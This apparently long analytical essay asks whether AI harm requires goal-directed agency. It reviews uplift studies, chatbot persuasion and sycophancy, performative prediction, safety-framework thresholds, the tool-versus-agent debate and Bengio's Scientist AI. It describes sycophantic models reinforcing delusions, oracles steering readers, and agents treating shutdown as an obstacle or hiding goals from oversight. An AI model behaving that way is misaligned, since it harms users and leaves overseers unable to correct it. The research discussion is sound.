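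Four people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (5.2 and 6.6 percent). This null result rules out very little because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner and had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

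The effect was much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology questions and design problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice questions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

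The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were missing some of the help the models could give. Laboratory work adds obstacles, because a beginner has to carry out each instruction by hand and notice when it is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models often gave wrong details on the task that needed the most exact answers, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. High test scores are therefore a poor guide to practical help. Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

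Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, but judges that it falls short of CB-2.

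The evidence for that judgement is mixed. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, graders could not reliably tell plans by general biologists from plans by plant specialists when both groups had the model. But the model presented guesses as facts, and users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. That suggests the most dangerous user, at least for now, is someone who already has some expertise. Anthropic had written in June that the previous version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

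Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the November version has not reached CB-2 either, but complains that nobody knows what result would have counted as reaching it. In one test of that version, no team's research plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for teams that had used Claude Opus 5.5.

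None of these assessments depends on whether the model has goals of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic controls who gets which answers, as one would expect if the harmful goals come from users.

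### Text that harms its reader

A model's answer can also do harm by changing what its reader believes. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot told to argue for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These are changes in how strongly people said they supported a candidate, and far fewer people would have changed their vote.

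In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

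Tailoring did seem to matter in a smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Persuasion can also do good. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot, which reduced their belief by about 20 percent for at least two months.

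In all of these experiments, researchers told the models what to argue, so the aim came from the prompt. A political campaign or a government could do the same. It is hard to say how much harm this could do outside an experiment, where people can close the chat window and hear from the other side. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

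Chatbots that reinforce delusions are a different case, because nobody tells them to do it. The likely cause is training that rewards agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

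Psychiatrists have published case reports of people whose delusions grew during long conversations in which a chatbot agreed with them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots too. There is good evidence that chatbots can reinforce a delusion, but it doesn't establish that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

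Whether we call this learned tendency to agree a goal or a habit makes little difference to the person whose delusion it confirms.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30 percent, depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing. If the figure is 30 percent or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank has a 95 percent chance of failing.

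| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave their money | 2% |
| 20% | Leave their money | 2% |
| 50% | Withdraw it | 95% |
| 95% | Withdraw it | 95% |

If the system publishes either a 2 percent or a 95 percent chance that the bank will fail, that forecast will turn out to be accurate. The system therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone, even though publishing the 95 percent forecast would ruin the bank.

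Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of such cases in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes that follows once people have reacted to its predictions. If z is an outcome and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on it, then retraining on the latest outcomes gives

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ).

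Suppose a system publishes a 40 percent forecast of failure for each of many similar banks. Depositors rush to withdraw, 95 percent of the banks fail, and retraining raises the forecast to 95 percent, where further retraining leaves it unchanged. If the system had started at 10 percent, only 2 percent of the banks would have failed, and retraining would have lowered the forecast to 2 percent. Neither the model nor the retraining selects forecasts for their effects, so an arbitrary starting forecast can determine whether most of the banks survive.

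Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if people's reactions are mild enough and the error function is well behaved. With one forecast and squared error, reactions are mild enough if a one-point change in the forecast always changes the real risk by clearly less than one point. The bank example doesn't meet this condition, because the risk jumps from 2 to 95 percent when the forecast reaches 30 percent.

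They also defined an optimal model as the one with the lowest error after counting the effects of its own predictions. If the bank fails with the forecast probability p, the forecast's average squared error is p(1 − p). This is about 0.020 for a forecast of 2 percent and 0.048 for 95 percent, so the optimal forecast is the harmless one. But if a rush to withdraw made the bank fail 99.5 percent of the time, a forecast of 99.5 percent would have an error of only 0.005. The optimal forecast would then ruin the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a month of normal business with a small chance of failure.

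A system that chose its forecasts this way would be goal-directed by the definition used here, with accuracy as its goal. Causing the bank to fail would serve that goal, even though the system would have no goal concerning the bank.

People who studied oracle AI, meaning systems that only answer questions, worried that a system without goals of its own could cause great harm. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed a counterfactual oracle. A machine occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. Only the erased answers count towards the oracle's score, so it gains nothing from influencing its readers.

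A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody published its forecast. This removes its incentive to cause the outcome it predicts, but publishing the forecast can still cause that outcome. For example, a bank might have a 35 percent chance of failing if nobody published a forecast, so the oracle would answer 35 percent. If its operators published that figure, depositors would rush to withdraw and the chance of failure would rise to 95 percent. Even if training can remove a predictor's incentive to influence outcomes, the people who publish its answers still have to consider the effects of publishing them.

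In the simple version of the story, the goal-directed behaviour comes from the depositors, who are each sensibly trying to protect their own money.

### Errors and side effects that add up

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospitals treated high costs as a sign of high need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as needing less help. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They reported that health systems applied programs of this type to about 200 million people a year.

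The program predicted costs reasonably well and had no goals of its own. The hospitals wanted to help the patients who needed it most, but they relied on predicted cost instead of a measure of need.

Widespread use of one model also removes some of the protection that people get from making different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 doctors each advise one patient about the same rare drug combination, and each doctor has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten patients get bad advice, and a second opinion will usually correct it. If the doctors all rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance of having learned the wrong advice, the average is still ten patients, but either nobody gets bad advice or all 1,000 patients do. A second opinion won't correct the error if the other doctor uses the same model.

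Harm can also build up from uses that are each harmless. A route planner that sends one driver down a quiet street does no damage, but if it sends thousands down the same street, an ambulance may not get through. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class such effects as systemic risks, a category separate from misuse and misalignment, and note that they "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". Their examples include mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and people who grow too dependent on AI to think for themselves.

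Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in 2025 that such changes could end in a permanent loss of human influence. Governments and companies currently have to take people into account, partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, institutions could stop serving them without any AI system having planned it. This claim is much more speculative than the one about hospitals, and it assumes that people would not use their remaining influence to change course. The pressure comes from competition between companies and states, each of which may have good reasons for every step.

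### How safety frameworks divide the risks

AI companies have to decide in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Some thresholds in their frameworks concern the help a model can give people, and others concern what it can do by itself. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a threshold describes something an AI system might help someone do or might do on its own.

| Framework | Help given to people | What the system can do itself |
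|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human intervention |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known weapons, or replaces rare experts in making new ones | Acts towards a goal and hides this from oversight, in a setting where people rely on it heavily |
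| Google DeepMind | Substantially increases the harm that people with modest resources could do | Reasons well enough about achieving its aims to undermine human control |
| EU code of practice | Makes it easier for attackers to develop or use weapons | Leaves people unable to direct, change or shut down the model reliably |

The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The EU code names the risks but lets companies set their own levels. The code includes harmful manipulation among its main risks, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 and deals with it mainly through usage rules for its products.

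A model without goals could cross any threshold in the middle column. It could also cross some of those on the right, because "without human intervention" describes how much of the work the model can do, not who decided that the work should be done. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A criminal could still be the one who tells Astra to start an attack, even though the announcement says that, with the right tools and access, the model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

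OpenAI makes the same distinction in its rules for the lower cybersecurity threshold. It requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a model at that level to the public, and safeguards against misalignment before using one internally on a large scale. The capability is the same in both cases, but OpenAI worries more about users' goals in a public release and more about the model's goals in internal use.

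The thresholds on the right also cover capabilities that the laboratory trial could not measure. Hong and colleagues' novices mostly failed at work they had to do by hand. A model can meet OpenAI's critical threshold for biology either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. If a model could do the second, novices' clumsiness would not matter, whether or not the model had goals of its own.

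### Is there always an agent somewhere?

People who think that dangerous capability requires agency can reply that a person and their tool together form an agent. A murderer with a knife is goal-directed even though the knife has no goals, and by the same reasoning so is a terrorist with a chatbot. On this view, none of these cases is an example of harm without agency.

| What happens | Who is pursuing a goal | Is that goal harmful? |
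|---|---|---|
| Someone gets a model's help in making a weapon | The user | Yes |
| A campaign uses a model to deceive voters | The campaign | Yes |
| A chatbot confirms a delusion | The user, who wants to talk, and the developer, who wants satisfied users | No |
| A forecast starts a run on a bank | Each depositor | No |
| Hospitals follow a biased prediction | The hospitals | No |

The reply works for the first two cases. In the others, people with goals are involved, but none of them intends the harm, so their agency doesn't explain it the way the terrorist's does. People with goals are involved in nearly everything that happens in a society, including traffic accidents. If their involvement is enough, the claim that great harm requires agency is true, but we learn almost nothing about AI from it.

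Even where the reply works, accepting it means giving up the claim that mattered most to developers, that building a model without goals prevents the harm. If the agent can be the user, developers still need to control what the model knows, whom it answers and what it is connected to. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the usual story about AI with its own goals assumes a system at least as generally capable as a person. Misuse does not require such a system, as the drug-design program showed.

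The reply does support a narrower claim, that when deliberate harm meets resistance, someone or something has to keep trying. If that is a person, police can arrest them, a company can close their account, or they may lose their nerve after several failed attempts. A model without goals will not then look for another user to finish the job. In a takeover by a goal-directed AI system, the system itself would keep trying, and most of these checks would not apply.

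A system's lack of its own goals gives more protection when the person using it still has to do much of the work. Someone who spends months in a laboratory with a chatbot's advice has many chances to fail or reconsider. But if the person can type a one-sentence goal into a scaffold and leave it running, the scaffold and the model do the retrying, without needing the person's skill, patience or continued attention.

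## Are tools as capable as agents?

Someone who gives a model a goal and lets it act unattended through a scaffold could instead ask the same model for a plan and carry it out themselves. If that plan would be as good as the agent's, developers could offer most of the benefits of advanced AI while leaving every action to people. People have argued about this since 2012, mixing the question of whether tools are as useful as agents with the question of whether they can be as intelligent.

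### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. A forum user reposted this part of the critique, which compares two sets of instructions, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
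| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D | The same |
| 2 | Show a person that action, its likely results and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He thought nearly all software could run this way. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, could instead have displayed its top answers with a score for each. As long as programmers can separate scoring the options from acting on the best one, they can leave out the instruction to act.

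Unlike an agent locked in a box, a tool in this sense has no aim that it would pursue if someone let it out. Karnofsky also expected the objection that a system must act to gather data. His tool treats its data set D as fixed, and if more data would help, it reports what to collect and why. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that security measures should be used to stop them, and so conceded that people may prefer agents even if tools are safer.

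### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by pointing out that most software acts without a user's approval. A car changes its fuel mix automatically, and a computer reallocates memory the same way. We tend to think of software as making suggestions because we mostly see the parts that interact with us.

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that "show the user a plan" is much harder to program than it sounds. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code that predict the outcome of every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky counted four parts that the sketch leaves unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking all of them, and explaining it. Anyone can work out what a series of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but it took about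 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beats people at problems like this has to do original research, which is much harder than comparing routes.

Explanations also cause problems. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, too large for a user to read. A designer might therefore have the system choose explanations for their effect on the user, but the system would then be optimising the user's state of mind too. If it scores explanations by how well things turn out, it can end up choosing a lie that leads to a good outcome. If it scores them by how accurate the user's beliefs become, it may favour predictions that come true because the user believes them, such as a forecast of a bank's failure that leads customers to withdraw their money.

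*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests a way around part of this problem. The system should score advice by what would happen *if* the client took it, and ignore how likely the client is to take it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client follows it and 0 otherwise, and that an honest description would persuade 60 percent of clients and a slanted one 95 percent. Both descriptions score 10 under this rule, whereas a system that counted the chance of acceptance would score them 6 and 9.5 and so favour the slanted one.

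| What the system maximises | Honest description | Slanted description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance × value if accepted | 6 | 9.5 |
| Value if accepted | 10 | 10 |

Under the second rule, an adviser gains nothing by slanting the description. But the rule doesn't make a plan easier to check, and Drexler warns that competition may still favour whichever adviser appeals most to customers.

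### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole.

Suppose a person's step takes a fraction h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The original time was 1, and the new time is h for the person plus (1 − h)/s for the rest, so

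overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/h.

| Person's share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| One twentieth | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the last row, where the rest of the process is 100 times faster, the person accounts for 84 percent of the remaining time. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that is half as fast as its rivals has a crippling disadvantage.

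People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern says that by around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Karnofsky's separation of calculating an action from carrying it out works best for a single decision. In a long task, the system can't calculate its next action until it has the result of the last one, so a person has to approve each action in turn. If a programming job takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals take 100 minutes, and many people would start approving without reading.

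Drexler replies that people can set the objectives of the process and monitor it, intervening if necessary, without having to take part in every step. Neither needs to slow it down. But he makes this argument about basic AI research, and says that applications that directly affect the world raise different concerns. Monitoring didn't save the trading firm Knight Capital, one of Gwern's examples. Its losses mounted before anyone could work out what had gone wrong.

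The delay from keeping a person involved also matters less when the rest of the process is slow. If a drug trial takes three years, a week spent reviewing an AI system's choice of molecule adds less than 1 percent to the total time. The economic argument for removing the person is therefore quite weak for drug trials, though it is very strong for trading.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

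Gwern also argues that a system that can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will end up more intelligent than one that takes whatever data it gets.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the melting point of an alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests. If each test instead splits the remaining range in half, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

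Gwern also points to AlphaGo, whose networks first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that people had never reached. Go programs trained only on human games can also fail against moves so bad that no human would play them, because the positions that follow weren't in their training data.

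These are good reasons to let a system choose its data and experiments, but they don't show that the finished product has to act. Once trained, AlphaGo could display a move for a person to play. The halving rule selects tests for their results, so it is goal-directed in a small way, but a person could run them.

Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Nearly all language models use attention, including base models that only predict text. If using attention counts as agency, the usual examples of tools are already agents, and the argument has little bearing on whether a system must act on the world to be intelligent.

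He also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions, so its options include all of a tool's options:

best result from answers and actions ≥ best result from answers alone.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems. Gwern notes that a real agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for exploring to be worthwhile. With a fixed amount of training, learning which actions help can leave less practice for improving the answers. The proof also assumes that everything else stays the same, but a hospital might let a diagnostic tool read every patient's record and refuse the same access to a system that can write prescriptions. The tool could then make better diagnoses. The inequality also allows the tool and the agent to perform equally well, as Gwern acknowledges.

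Gwern is more persuasive when he argues that the category of tools is unstable. Google Maps only displays routes, but Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. Gwern calls this a "secret agent". He also describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. One of its designers called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could lead users towards "a different state". Both versions only display videos, so both are tools on Karnofsky's test, yet the newer one selects videos for their effect on the viewer. Removing a system's ability to act is therefore not enough to make it like the route planner Karnofsky had in mind.

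### The plan to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or people could end up consulting the tool constantly and always doing what it recommends.

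One commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create agents, since an agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest building an agent and then stop. Another commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps only considers roads, and Armstrong's argument needs a planner that can represent itself and what it would do with more freedom. He accepted that it was an open question how far his example applied to real systems.

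Language models meet that condition better than the software of the time did, because their training text describes AI agents at length. But Armstrong overstates this when he says the tool is "motivated" to make us turn it into an agent. In Veedrac's paperclip story, a text predictor with no wants of its own proposed a program that would have worked much like an agent.

### Long tasks and wanting

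Nate Soares went further in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that two facts about the language models of the time were more or less the same: they were poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want anything, which some people found reassuring.

Soares uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might say that one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to fetch apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks involve surprises, and a system will rarely finish them unless it returns to its target after each one. Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended, and that an attempt to switch the system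 off is another obstacle to reaching it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that a system can be very good at saying which action would best achieve X without wanting X. If asked about Y, it will help with Y instead. Arguments about takeover depend on a system having wants that people can't control, but people can control this system with a prompt.

Soares had earlier argued that answers alone may not be enough, because the world is too complicated to plan for in advance. For a research project with 20 experiments, each with three possible results, a complete plan written at the start would need about 3.5 billion branches. Something has to look at the actual results and think again. But as critics pointed out, a person can ask the model again after each experiment, and then the person keeps the project directed at its goal. A scaffold can do the same.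 Soares's claim is therefore convincing for the whole system that completes a long task, but it doesn't follow that the model inside has a lasting aim.

Training could still give a model a long-term goal. But one critic imagined a six-month project in which a person rates every hour of the model's work by how promising it looks. The model might then learn to get high ratings each hour without ever adopting the project's outcome as a goal. It is unclear whether it would do the project as well as a model trained on final results.

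Another critic predicted that AI would soon write novels as good as those in an ordinary bookshop, and gave 85 percent odds that, if it did, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do so. The prediction is hard to score because nobody had settled how to measure "tool-like". *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* measures a related property, adaptability. Models' scores on a simple test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. This fits the idea that coping with surprises is central to long tasks. But better models tend to be better at everything, which could explain the correlation. A model can also adapt well on behalf of whoever is prompting it, so a high score doesn't necessarily make it less tool-like.

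### Intelligence as a set of services

Drexler thinks the debate overemphasizes single agents. In his model, general intelligence is a large collection of services that each perform a limited task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. He sees no need for one system that can do everything, because no single job requires every skill.

In his example of engineering design, one component talks with people about what they want, and another turns this into technical specifications. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. People compare the designs and decide what to build. The system may design better than any human team, though no component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. Involving people takes time but also adds value, because finding out what they want is part of good design.

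Machine translation is another of his examples, because a translation system can use almost unlimited knowledge of the world and still only translate. AlphaFold likewise only predicts protein structures, and Barak's comparison of a language model to a forklift relies on a similar idea.

Drexler's model allows for agents as one kind of service. He expects that people will eventually build powerful, general agents unless someone prevents it, but he claims there is little practical reason to build them. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions with Drexler about the model, describes the ideas as important but expresses scepticism about many of the conclusions. Nick Bostrom had already objected to relying on special-purpose software, arguing that a modern economy has too many tasks and that they change before anyone finishes writing programs for them.

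A single language model can translate, write code and plan a journey, so nobody has to build a separate program for each task. This partly answers Bostrom's objection, but it also undermines part of Drexler's argument. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected more specialised systems and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than a well-organised set of services.

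### Do coherent systems need goals?

A mathematical argument led some people to expect that advanced AI would be goal-directed. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes, a trader can repeatedly charge it three pence to end up with the fruit it started with. Coherence theorems show that an agent avoids such losses if its preferences fit a utility function and it maximises the expected value of that function. This seemed to imply that a sufficiently intelligent system would end up pursuing goals.

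In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. The first premise is also a problem for measures of goal-directedness, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* relies on it too. The agent with the fruit, for example, might enjoy swapping.

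Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but thinks it misses what happens inside a system. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings, so the user pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings. An observer could invent a utility function under which these choices make sense. But if the program prefers to save money and get a better membership, and weighs these inconsistently, it or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Such corrections usually make a system waste less and work more consistently toward the same outcomes.

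Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also acts only on existing preferences, so it gives little reason to expect a pure predictor to acquire any. Training on outcomes is a more likely source of preferences. Shah himself later wrote that deep reinforcement learning would probably lead to strongly goal-directed systems.

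### What has happened since

For several years Karnofsky's picture looked roughly right, because the most capable AI systems the public used were chatbots, which answered questions and left people to act. Then developers put the same kind of model into scaffolds, and the results improved quickly.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

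Gwern's economic forecast has held up well. A client who needs finished work has an obvious reason to prefer a system that delivers it to one that explains how to do it, and agents can now deliver it in a large minority of cases. Drexler's forecast was less accurate about the demand for general agents. But each freelance project is a bounded task, much like one of the services he described, and an agent can complete it without any aim beyond the job.

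However, the index doesn't compare agents with tools. The systems were agents in both years, so the sixteenfold rise reflects better models and scaffolds, not an advantage of acting over advising. A system that only gives advice can't score, because the index counts completed work. A fair test would let freelancers consult a model, then compare the quality and speed of their work with those of the same model working alone. If the quality were the same, agents would be cheaper and faster but not more intelligent.

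Even that test would not account for how the model became so capable. Developers train current models heavily on tasks where the reward depends on the result. A freelancer who uses one only for advice may still be relying on abilities it gained from training as an agent, along with any habits it picked up there. AlphaFold shows that a system trained only to predict can be very capable in one field. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can advise on long, varied projects as well as the best agents carry them out. Bengio and colleagues hope to achieve roughly this with a design they call Scientist AI.

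## Can a highly capable predictor be kept free of goals?

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would know a great deal about the world but have no preference about what happens in it. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described Scientist AI as something researchers were still building.

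The 2025 design has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely. They also expected it to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

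*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument about its central component, the Predictor.

### A program that returns probabilities

The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the probability is 0.05. A language model's probabilities concern only which words come next, so it can give a high probability to a false claim that people often repeat.

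If y is the statement, x is anything the user wants to assume, and D is the training data, the aim is

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D).

Q is the Predictor's answer. P is the answer of an ideal reasoner who starts with a very broad range of explanations of the world, gives simpler ones more weight, then adjusts the weights by how well each explains the data. Nobody can compute P exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on this calculation and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are poor.

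For harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The Explainer only makes suggestions, so its designers think it matters less if some are misleading.

### Separating claims from facts

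People write most text for a purpose. Before training, a process called contextualisation therefore turns every item in the data into either a fact or a record that someone said something.

| Raw item | What goes into the training data | What the Predictor has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement of Zagreb's average temperature in 2024 | The measurement, as a fact | Nothing further |
| A claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" that this is so | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
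| "Hello!" | A record that a named person said "Hello!" | Nothing further, since a greeting is neither true nor false |

Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with text that says the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would tend to say so too, but the Predictor would mostly learn more about the people who write it.

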